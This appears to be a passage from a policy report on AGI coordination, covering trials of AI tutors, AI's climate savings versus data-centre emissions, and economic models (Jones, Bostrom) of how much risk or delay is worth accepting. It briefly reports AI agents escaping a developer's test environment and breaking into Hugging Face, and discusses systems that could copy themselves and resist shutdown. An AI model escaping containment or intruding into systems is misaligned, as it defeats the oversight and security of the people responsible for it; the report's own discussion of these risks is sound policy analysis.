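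These are good results for six weeks, but the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot. Only students with a place were offered the 18 extra hours of supervised English. A fairer test of the chatbot would have given the comparison group the same hours with a teacher and a textbook.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gain of 0.31 standard deviations with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which implies that a normal year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2. The gain looks so large in years because ordinary schooling adds so little. On the English result alone, the same conversion gives 1.1 to 1.5 years. They also estimate that a full year of the programme could add 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, which would be comparable to Bloom's figure. That estimate assumes that every extra session would help as much as the first twelve. It also relies partly on comparing students who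 came often with students who came rarely, and the keener students may have learned more for other reasons.

Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared an AI tutor with good classroom teaching in a trial of 194 students on an introductory physics course. One week, half the students studied a topic at home with the tutor while the others attended a class built around group problem-solving. The next week they swapped. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in slightly less time. The instructors had given the tutor the correct solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. But the students were able and motivated, the experiment covered only two lessons, and the tests came straight afterwards, so the trial did not measure how much students remembered in the longer term.

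Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that a chatbot can also do harm. They gave nearly 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye four maths sessions. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answer, and some with only their books. All then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
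|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer, so they got less practice than students who had to work the problems out. The hints prevented this harm, but students who got them did no better on the exam than students who had only books. Teachers who judged either chatbot by the practice scores would have thought it was a great success.

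GPT-4 also got about half of the problems wrong, a weakness largely fixed in newer models. Better accuracy might not solve the problem Bastani found, because students have more reason to copy a chatbot that is always right. An AGI could do any homework a school sets, so schools would depend even more on tutors designed to withhold answers.

In late 2025, Google and the British maths platform Eedi published a trial with 165 students at five secondary schools. Google's LearnLM model drafted the tutor's messages, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with almost no changes. When students moved on to a new topic, those who had worked with LearnLM solved 66% of the first problems, compared with 61% for those who had only human tutors. The trial was too small to establish that LearnLM is the better tutor, but the approval rate suggests that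 one person could supervise several conversations at once.

The trials suggest that results depend less on how capable the model is than on whether the student still has to think. In Nigeria, in Britain and at Harvard, teachers or researchers decided in advance how the tutor should behave. In Türkiye, the students who did worst used the same underlying model as those who got hints.

### Electricity, devices and teachers

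The Nigerian researchers chose schools that already had computer labs, but power cuts and internet failures still disrupted the sessions. In 2023, UNESCO reported that about a quarter of the world's primary schools had no electricity and only 40% had an internet connection. De Simone and colleagues estimate that their programme produced the equivalent of 3.2 years of schooling for every $100 spent. A country that had to install the labs and power supply first would pay considerably more.

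Phones may be a cheaper way to provide AI tutoring. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Ghana that gave students a phone for an hour a week to use an AI maths tutor through a messaging app. Their scores rose 0.36 standard deviations more than those of students without access.

A text chatbot also requires a student who can read. About 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text, according to World Bank figures quoted by De Simone and colleagues. AI tutors that use speech could help these children, but an adult would still have to bring them to the lesson and keep them working. In Benin City, students given a place attended only 72% of sessions on average, even though they had volunteered.

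Sub-Saharan Africa is short of teachers, and AI tutors don't remove the need for them. The tutors could make each teacher more effective, which is how the Nigerian programme used them. They could also widen gaps between students. Every group in Benin City gained, but richer students and those with better earlier marks gained more. Girls, who had started behind the boys, gained more than the boys did.

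None of this requires AGI, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and simpler software had already achieved similar results. In an earlier trial in India, a program that adjusted exercises to each child's level raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a half months. AGI might do better by following a child for years and identifying why they keep making the same mistake. It could not make a school buy computers or persuade a parent to send a daughter to class.

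Improving education also depends little on global coordination. One country's children learn no less when another's learn more, so governments have nothing to gain by defecting. National and local authorities decide what schools teach, whom they hire and how they spend their budgets. The UN's scientific panel warns that people will share AI's benefits fairly only if governments invest in infrastructure, skills, governance and international cooperation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. For schools, most of that investment would be domestic. The exceptions are money for poor countries, which Guterres's proposed global fund could supply, and common tests of whether a chatbot is safe for children. Governments could agree on both without a treaty on AGI.

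### How much AI could cut emissions

Guterres made a cautious version of the climate claim in July 2026, saying that AI, "used well", could speed up progress on climate (United Nations, 2026). Glenn's phrase about turning global warming around is much stronger. The temperature rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide people have added to the air, so cutting emissions slows the warming. Stopping it would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to about zero, and reversing it would require taking carbon dioxide out of the air.

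*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of what AI could contribute. Nicholas Stern, an economist at the London School of Economics, led the British government's influential 2006 review of the economics of climate change. The estimate covers three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases. All figures are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

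| Sector | Emissions in 2023 | What AI would do | Saving by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | Forecast supply and demand and manage batteries, so that grids can use more solar and wind power | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Help make substitutes that taste better and cost less | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | Arrange shared trips, find cheaper batteries and choose sites for chargers | 0.5 to 0.6 |
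| Total | 27.2 | | 3.2 to 5.4 |

The total equals about 6 to 9% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024.

For most of the technologies, Stern and colleagues estimated how many more people would adopt them. They rated each technology on a five-point scale for affordability, attractiveness (such as taste) and accessibility. They matched the combined rating to a market share using the S-shaped curve that similar technologies had followed, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They then estimated how much AI would improve the ratings by 2035 and used the curve to find the new share.

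For power, they expected AI to have little effect on how much solar and wind capacity countries build, because solar and wind are already cheap. The saving comes from getting up to 20% more electricity out of that capacity.

The method's steps are transparent, but they depend heavily on judgement, especially for food. Almost all of the gap between 3.2 and 5.4 billion tonnes comes from how quickly people give up meat and milk. Without AI, Stern and colleagues expect substitutes to have 8 to 14% of the market in 2035. With AI, they expect 18 to 33%, or 27 to 50% in a "highly ambitious" case in which substitutes cost no more than meat and milk. Americans bought less plant-based meat each year from 2022 to 2024, so even the lower range would need a sharp change in taste. Leaving out food reduces the saving to about 2.3 billion tonnes.

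Even the full saving would not reverse global warming. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, according to the UN's climate scientists. If the saving continued at the 2035 rate until 2100, it would prevent roughly 0.1 to 0.16°C of warming. This estimate is rough because it treats methane from cattle like carbon dioxide and ignores that the saving in the power sector would shrink as grids became cleaner. Stern and colleagues left out other sectors, such as steel and cement, and any future AI that works differently from today's.

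### What data centres use

AI also adds to emissions. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3% of world demand, up from 485 in 2025. It expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period, after rising 50% in 2025.

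It projects that data centres of all kinds will cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, twice as much as now. A year earlier, it had projected 300 million tonnes for 2035, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The new figure is about 2% of what the electricity sector will be emitting by then.

Stern's lowest estimate of the savings is nine times that amount, so AI would offset its own emissions if only about a ninth of those savings materialised. Stern and colleagues used a higher range for data centre emissions, 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, and still found that the savings were larger.

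This comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the emissions are more certain than the savings. Companies are already building the data centres and have paid for much of the equipment, while the savings depend on decisions that farmers, drivers, grid operators and diners have yet to make. Most of the computing also has nothing to do with the climate, so AI companies would emit the 350 million tonnes even if nobody used AI to cut emissions.

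### Finding a technology and getting it built

AI is already good at searching for new technologies. Stern and colleagues mention Google DeepMind's GNoME, which identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells. But someone still has to make each promising material in a laboratory, find a way to produce it cheaply, pay for a factory, and sell the product to customers who already own a working alternative.

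The IEA has estimated that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. AGI could be a great help with these. The rest will come from products that companies already sell, such as solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, which the world mainly needs to build faster.

Money is one obstacle to building clean energy projects. Africa has about 60% of the world's best sites for solar power but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. Lenders charge more where they expect more risk, and Stern and colleagues think AI could help by assessing individual projects more accurately. But a more accurate assessment won't help when the risk is real, for example when a state power company doesn't pay its bills.

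Grids are another constraint. A new transmission line in a rich country typically takes four to eight years, mostly because of permits, objections and equipment shortages. Data centres can make this worse by competing with wind farms and car chargers for transformers and grid connections, which *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists among the bottlenecks that hold up new data centres. But technology companies are also the largest corporate buyers of renewable power, so they pay for some of the new supply.

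Energy companies are slow to use even the AI they could buy today. In an IEA survey, they named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Data is also scarce, as open-data policies for electricity cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. A more intelligent model wouldn't remove these barriers, except perhaps by needing less skill to operate.

### When savings lead to more use

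Efficiency often saves less energy than engineers expect, because people use more of a service when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose AI halves the energy needed for each kilometre of travel, and people respond to the lower price by travelling 40% further. Energy use then falls to 70% of its old level instead of 50%, so two-fifths of the expected saving is lost. If people travelled twice as far, there would be no saving.

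AI itself is an example of rebound. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If that held in 2025, when AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they must have done the equivalent of at least 15 times as much work. Not all of that growth is rebound, because new models can also do things that nobody could buy before. The IEA points to video generation and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

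Stern and colleagues left out of their estimate both rebound effects and what AI does for polluting industries, such as helping oil companies find and extract oil more cheaply. Rebound effects matter more in some sectors than in others. When cheap solar power leads people to run their air conditioners longer, the extra emissions are small. Cheap shared taxis could do more damage if they drew people away from trains and bicycles. Meat substitutes might lower the price of beef, leading other people to eat more of it. Stern and colleagues note that some rebounds could help, for instance if the saved energy were used to capture carbon.

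AI could slightly lower or slightly raise total energy demand, because it could both save energy and speed up economic growth. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to using them. It also estimates that faster growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%. In the IEA's analysis, energy policies and advances in energy technology affect demand much more than this extra growth would.

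### The other agreement

Climate differs from schooling because one country's emissions warm all the others. Stern and colleagues estimate the emissions AI could save beyond a baseline in which governments carry out the climate pledges they have announced. Those pledges are in doubt. The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, as summarised by Carbon Brief (Evans, 2026). At the COP31 climate talks in Türkiye in November 2026, governments failed to adopt a goal of 35% electrification by 2035.

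Many countries are electrifying anyway. The conflict around the Strait of Hormuz has disrupted energy supplies so badly that governments now want more domestic energy, and the IEA thinks global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. The most promising way for AI to help is by making clean technology cheaper than fossil fuels. Countries would then adopt it for their own benefit, with less need to cooperate. Companies similarly accepted the ban on CFCs once they had substitutes to sell.

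That works only where the clean option is also profitable. Closing a coal plant with 30 years of life left costs its owner money, even when a new solar farm would be cheaper than a new coal plant. Taking carbon dioxide out of the air is the extreme case, since it produces little that anyone wants to buy. To lower the temperature by 0.1°C, people would have to remove about 220 billion tonnes, more than five years of emissions at the 2024 rate. At $100 a tonne, a price companies in the field still hope to reach, this would cost $22 trillion. If AGI halved the price, governments would still have to agree on who would pay the remaining $11 trillion.

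AGI could make a climate agreement cheaper to keep, but governments would still need an agreement to reverse warming as Glenn hopes. They would not need a treaty on AGI to get the savings in Stern's estimate, because it assumes AI much like today's. Limits on training larger models would still allow power grids to use existing forecasting tools, and would probably reduce the electricity that data centres need.

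The two agreements could help each other in one small way. The IEA wants AI companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, and inspectors who monitored data centres under an AI treaty would collect much of that information. But the United States, which would be essential to limits on AGI, has left the Paris Agreement, and a deal on frontier models would not bring it back.

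## What coordination costs and when it is worth it

Hospitals, schools and power grids can keep using today's AI whether or not governments agree on limits for more capable systems. The main benefit of such an agreement would be a lower chance of catastrophe. People would have to pay for an institution, comply with its rules and perhaps wait longer for AGI's benefits. They would also risk adopting bad rules that are hard to change, or creating an authority that someone could abuse.

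Running an inspectorate is cheap. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the agency's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million (roughly $500 million), including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in as much as the whole regular budget about every three days.

Getting governments to pay is harder. The IAEA's members froze its budget without allowing for rising prices, which amounts to a cut of 3.8% a year. The plan for 2027 repeats the cut, according to the G77 (2026), a group of developing countries. In June 2026 the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid their contributions, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*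 describes how tight budgets made the IAEA rely more on voluntary payments for programmes that particular governments considered vital. An AGI agency funded this way might inspect whatever worried its donors and neglect the donors' own laboratories. The UN could not easily make up a shortfall, since its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

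For companies, the expensive rules are those that stop them from using equipment they have already bought. Audits and evaluators would cost $200 million a year if ten frontier developers each spent $20 million on them. A rule that left 100,000 advanced chips idle for a year would cost about $1.75 billion in lost rent, at $2 per chip per hour.

Delay could do far more harm than either. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience, points out that 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AGI could prevent most of these deaths. If it could, a year's delay would lead to tens of millions of deaths. If AGI only brought somewhat better drugs after the usual trials, delay would do much less harm.

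Rules that governments write too early can be hard to undo. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a weapon before 1967, so India, which first tested one in 1974, would have to give up its weapons to join. An AGI treaty could lock in a compute limit that better algorithms soon make useless, while companies keep paying to comply. Bostrom argues that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, making progress more abrupt when it ends.

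The risk of abuse is the hardest drawback to estimate. An agency that could find and shut down every large computing cluster could also protect favoured companies or cripple a government's rivals. Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, or that a temporary ban could become permanent. Governments could reduce this risk by letting the agency inspect and report while they kept the power to enforce, but enforcement would then depend again on the most powerful states.

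### A break-even rule

A simple inequality brings most of these costs together. Coordination pays if

Δp × (H × B + W) > d × B + C

where

- Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe
- B is the yearly benefit of AGI
- H is the number of years of benefit at stake
- W is the value of what exists already and a catastrophe would destroy
- d is the delay in years
- C is the direct cost of institutions and compliance.

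The left side is the expected loss that coordination prevents, and the right side is what people give up for it. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of benefits and nothing else, and coordination delays AGI by one year at no direct cost. Then Δp × 50B must exceed B, so coordination must lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points.

| Case, with H = 50 | Fall in probability needed |
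|---|---|
| One year's delay, W = 0, C = 0 | 2 points |
| The same, but W = 100B | 0.67 points |
| One year's delay, W = 0, with a one-in-four chance that the effort works | 8 points if it works |
| 90 days' delay, W = 0, C = 0 | 0.5 points |
| No delay, W = 0, C = 0.01B | 0.02 points |

The direct cost of coordination hardly matters if AGI is as valuable as its supporters expect. If B is $10 trillion a year and C is 0.01B, then C is $100 billion, about 200 times the IAEA's regular budget. Adding that amount to a one-year delay raises the threshold only from 2 to 2.02 points.

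W matters much more. If AGI added a tenth to world output and a catastrophe destroyed 50 years of existing output, W would be 500B and the threshold for a one-year delay would be 0.18 points. The less AGI adds to what people already have, the easier it is to justify delay, so people who expect only modest benefits should be more willing to wait, provided they believe in the danger.

These thresholds also have to be compared with the initial risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5%, cutting it by 2 percentage points would remove two-fifths of it, and cutting it by 8 points is impossible. At that level of risk, an effort with a one-in-four chance of working is not worth a guaranteed one-year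 delay, unless a catastrophe would also destroy much of what already exists.

The possibility of abuse raises the reduction in risk needed to make coordination worthwhile. If a new authority brings a 1% chance of a tyranny that destroys half the value at stake, that cancels half a point of the reduction, so the threshold rises from 2 points to 2.5. The threshold also rises if coordination could backfire. Suppose an effort has a one-in-four chance of working and an equal chance of raising the risk by 4 points, for instance by driving research underground. Leaving abuse aside, it would have to cut the risk by 12 points when it worked to achieve an average reduction of 2 points.

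The rule leaves out other dangers that change during a delay. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a delay gives people more time to make AI safe but also leaves them exposed for longer to threats that superintelligence could reduce, such as engineered viruses. Delay therefore tends to reduce total risk only when the risk from AI is high compared with the others.

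It also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. A delay does the most harm to people who are ill now, while many of those it protects are young or not yet born. A country with no frontier developer might gain safety and lose little, while California might lose jobs and tax revenue. The total could be positive even if the people who could block an agreement expected to lose from it.

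### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone, a starker choice than whether to coordinate.

In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% yearly risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to start. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, so it makes sense to stop at once.

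How long society should run the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which Jones measures with a number, γ. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption increases their wellbeing by the same amount whether they are rich or poor. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At γ = 2, extra consumption loses value faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction.

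A second version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest probability of extinction worth accepting for different rewards.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
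| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ of 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible than values of 1 or less, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra consumption can make people only so much better off. Longer life has no such limit in the model, since a lower risk of dying from disease directly offsets a higher risk of dying from AI. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on AI extending life, the benefit with the least evidence behind it. If AI brought only growth, the acceptable risk would be no higher than the researchers' median estimates.

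Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves, which coordination is supposed to provide. In *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden extends the model to include pauses, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause is best in certain cases.

Jones's model compares launching AI now with never launching it, which also affects what it implies about future generations. If AI halves death rates and people give the future much more weight, Jones finds that a one-off risk of up to about 90% is worth taking, because every later generation would live longer too. But nearly all of those generations would still benefit if people launched a safer system five years later, so the result is an argument against banning AI forever and has little bearing on a delay.

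In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today.

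The best amount to spend depends heavily on how much spending reduces the risk. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, it averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Even 1% of American GDP would be about $300 billion a year, or 600 times the IAEA's budget. Governments could usefully spend only a small part of that on inspections, so most of it would have to go to safety research. Jones's figures imply that governments should worry less about the cost of coordination than about whether it works.

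### How long to wait

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He looks for the timing that would give people alive today the longest expected lives, leaving future generations aside. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, their yearly risk of death would fall permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

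Assume that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it were launched and didn't kill everyone. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people a longer life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

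Bostrom then lets people wait. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety improves, while people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year. After a successful launch, the death rate is m₁, or 1/1,400. The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if this is negative. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
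|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Delaying AGI is worthwhile as long as another month of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths in that month. A long delay is not justified if safety work progresses very quickly, because the work will be finished early, or very slowly, because waiting is then pointless.

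Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test that system. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His plan conflicts with Russell's wish to solve the problem before anyone creates AGI, and it assumes that a developer can study such a system without losing control of it. Agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July, which makes that assumption look less reliable.

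Bostrom's argument for speed still leaves a large role for coordination. A leading developer could wait alone only until its rivals caught up, and he puts any current lead at a few months, which is shorter than most of the waits in the table. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

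His assumption about death rates also makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The true rate for people alive today will rise as they age, but it should stay below 1% for most of the next decade. If the formula uses a rate of 1%, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting almost nine years instead of eight months.

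The best timing also differs from person to person. Suppose the risk at launch is 20%. On Bostrom's assumptions, an 80-year-old with a 5.5% chance of dying within the year should accept a one-year delay only if it cuts the risk by about 4.7 percentage points, while a 25-year-old should accept it for a cut of less than a tenth of a point. Bostrom thinks that poor and ill people also have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives them priority would favour launching sooner.

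Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving out future generations, whom many living people care about. If including them raises the benefits at stake in the break-even rule from 50 years to 1,000, a one-year delay needs to cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A convention ratified by most countries would be an imperfect form of consent, but it would come closer than any company's decision to launch.

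Another difficulty is that Bostrom and Jones count only each person's chance of death. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 90% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 90% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second option. Jones notes that many would consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which would make the acceptable risk lower than the model implies.

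Bostrom warns in a forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that determining the best timeline would mean considering other important factors, and he does not present the calculations as a policy. The paper is most useful for showing that even people who care only about their own survival can have good reason to wait.

### If institutions set the pace

All these calculations assume that delaying AGI by a year delays its benefits by a year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the use of AI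 lags decades behind its invention where mistakes are dangerous.

How much a pause in AI progress would harm patients depends on the kind of bottleneck in drug testing. Suppose hospitals can start trials of 100 new drugs a year, while AI already supplies 150 promising ones a year. After four years, 200 drugs are waiting, enough to fill two years of trials. A one-year pause would then do patients little harm, unless the newer drugs would have been much better. But if every drug takes eight years to test, however many hospitals help, a cure that researchers find a year later reaches patients a year later.

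Medicine has both kinds of bottleneck. Many scientists report a backlog of untested ideas, which suggests that a short delay would lose less than a full year of benefits. If a one-year delay made benefits reach patients and customers only three months later, *d* would be 0.25 and the threshold would fall from 2 points to 0.5.

AGI's dangers may not face the bottlenecks that slow its benefits. A drug needs a regulator's approval before doctors can prescribe it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval. If harm can spread faster than benefits, waiting is more worthwhile than the simple rule implies.

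Kapoor and colleagues want governments to focus on resilience rather than on slowing AI, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That could mean fixing software before attackers exploit it or preparing hospitals for an engineered disease. They accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they criticise many of the industry's critics for focusing mainly on slowing capabilities. They also criticise AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will remove every institutional obstacle.

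They also want institutions to change. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to find ways to test drugs faster. Shared drug reviews and a common format for reporting AI incidents would not delay AGI, so *d* would be zero and even a tiny reduction in risk would justify the expense. These measures would also bring existing benefits to people sooner, which would partly compensate those who lose most from a delay in frontier AI development.

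The argument is less convincing as a case for having no limits on the most capable systems. Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new research organisation, STABL, and most of its proposed studies have not begun. Resilience works best against harm that people can repair, such as a hacked hospital or a wave of fraud. It would be a poor substitute for prevention if a system could copy itself widely and stop people from switching it off.

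### Sharing the benefits to win consent

An agreement can be worth its cost to the world as a whole but not to a country whose consent it needs. Suppose a limit on AI would give the world $100 billion a year in added safety, but one country would get only $4 billion of that while losing $10 billion in growth. That country would refuse to join. If the other members paid it $7 billion a year, it would gain $1 billion a year by joining, and they would still gain $89 billion between them.

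Instead of money, members could get computing power, access to advanced models, training for engineers, or new drugs at cost. To attract countries, the reward has to be something outsiders don't get. A published cure helps everyone, so it gives no government a reason to sign. Withholding medicine from patients because their government refused a treaty would be cruel, so computing power and training are better inducements.

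Sharing could also make the United States and China less eager to race. In the worked example of two developers competing for a prize of 100, a developer that raced alone got 90 and its rival got 10. Suppose an agreement guaranteed the loser 30 and left the winner 70. The two would then be in a prisoner's dilemma only if L, the further loss from a catastrophe, was below about 81, compared with 212 without sharing. If L was above 290, compared with 630 without sharing, each would hold back whatever the other did. With L at 100, sharing alone would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

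A promise to share the benefits of AGI only helps if the side that loses the race believes the winner will keep it. Before AGI exists, each side has a reason to make that promise, because it may persuade the other to slow down. Once one side has AGI, it no longer needs the other's restraint and may be too powerful for anyone to punish. A more decisive advantage would make a promise to share it more valuable but less credible. A government also can't be sure that its successor will keep the promise, and much of what it promised to share would belong to private companies.

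The NPT's promise to share civilian nuclear technology offers some evidence of how such bargains turn out. The IAEA has helped many states use the technology in hospitals, farming and power generation. Its technical cooperation programme expected to have €129.1 million in 2026, or about €700,000 for each of its 180 members. In February, the G77 complained that the fund for this work was too small. After more than half a century, the help still depends on what richer countries are willing to pay each year. Developing countries would have good reason to ask for more than a similar promise about AGI.

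A government that is promised money could ask for payment in advance. If it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that a promised $100 billion will arrive, it should prefer any payment above $10 billion now. A rich country that intends to keep its word would also save money by paying a smaller sum early. The Jones estimates suggest that rich countries could afford substantial payments if these made a catastrophe less likely.

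The most useful benefit to offer members would be computing power, but sending chips to dozens of countries would give inspectors many more places to watch. Members could instead own guaranteed computing hours in shared, monitored data centres. A host government might cut them off in a dispute, so members would need centres in several countries, with enough spare capacity to replace any one of them.
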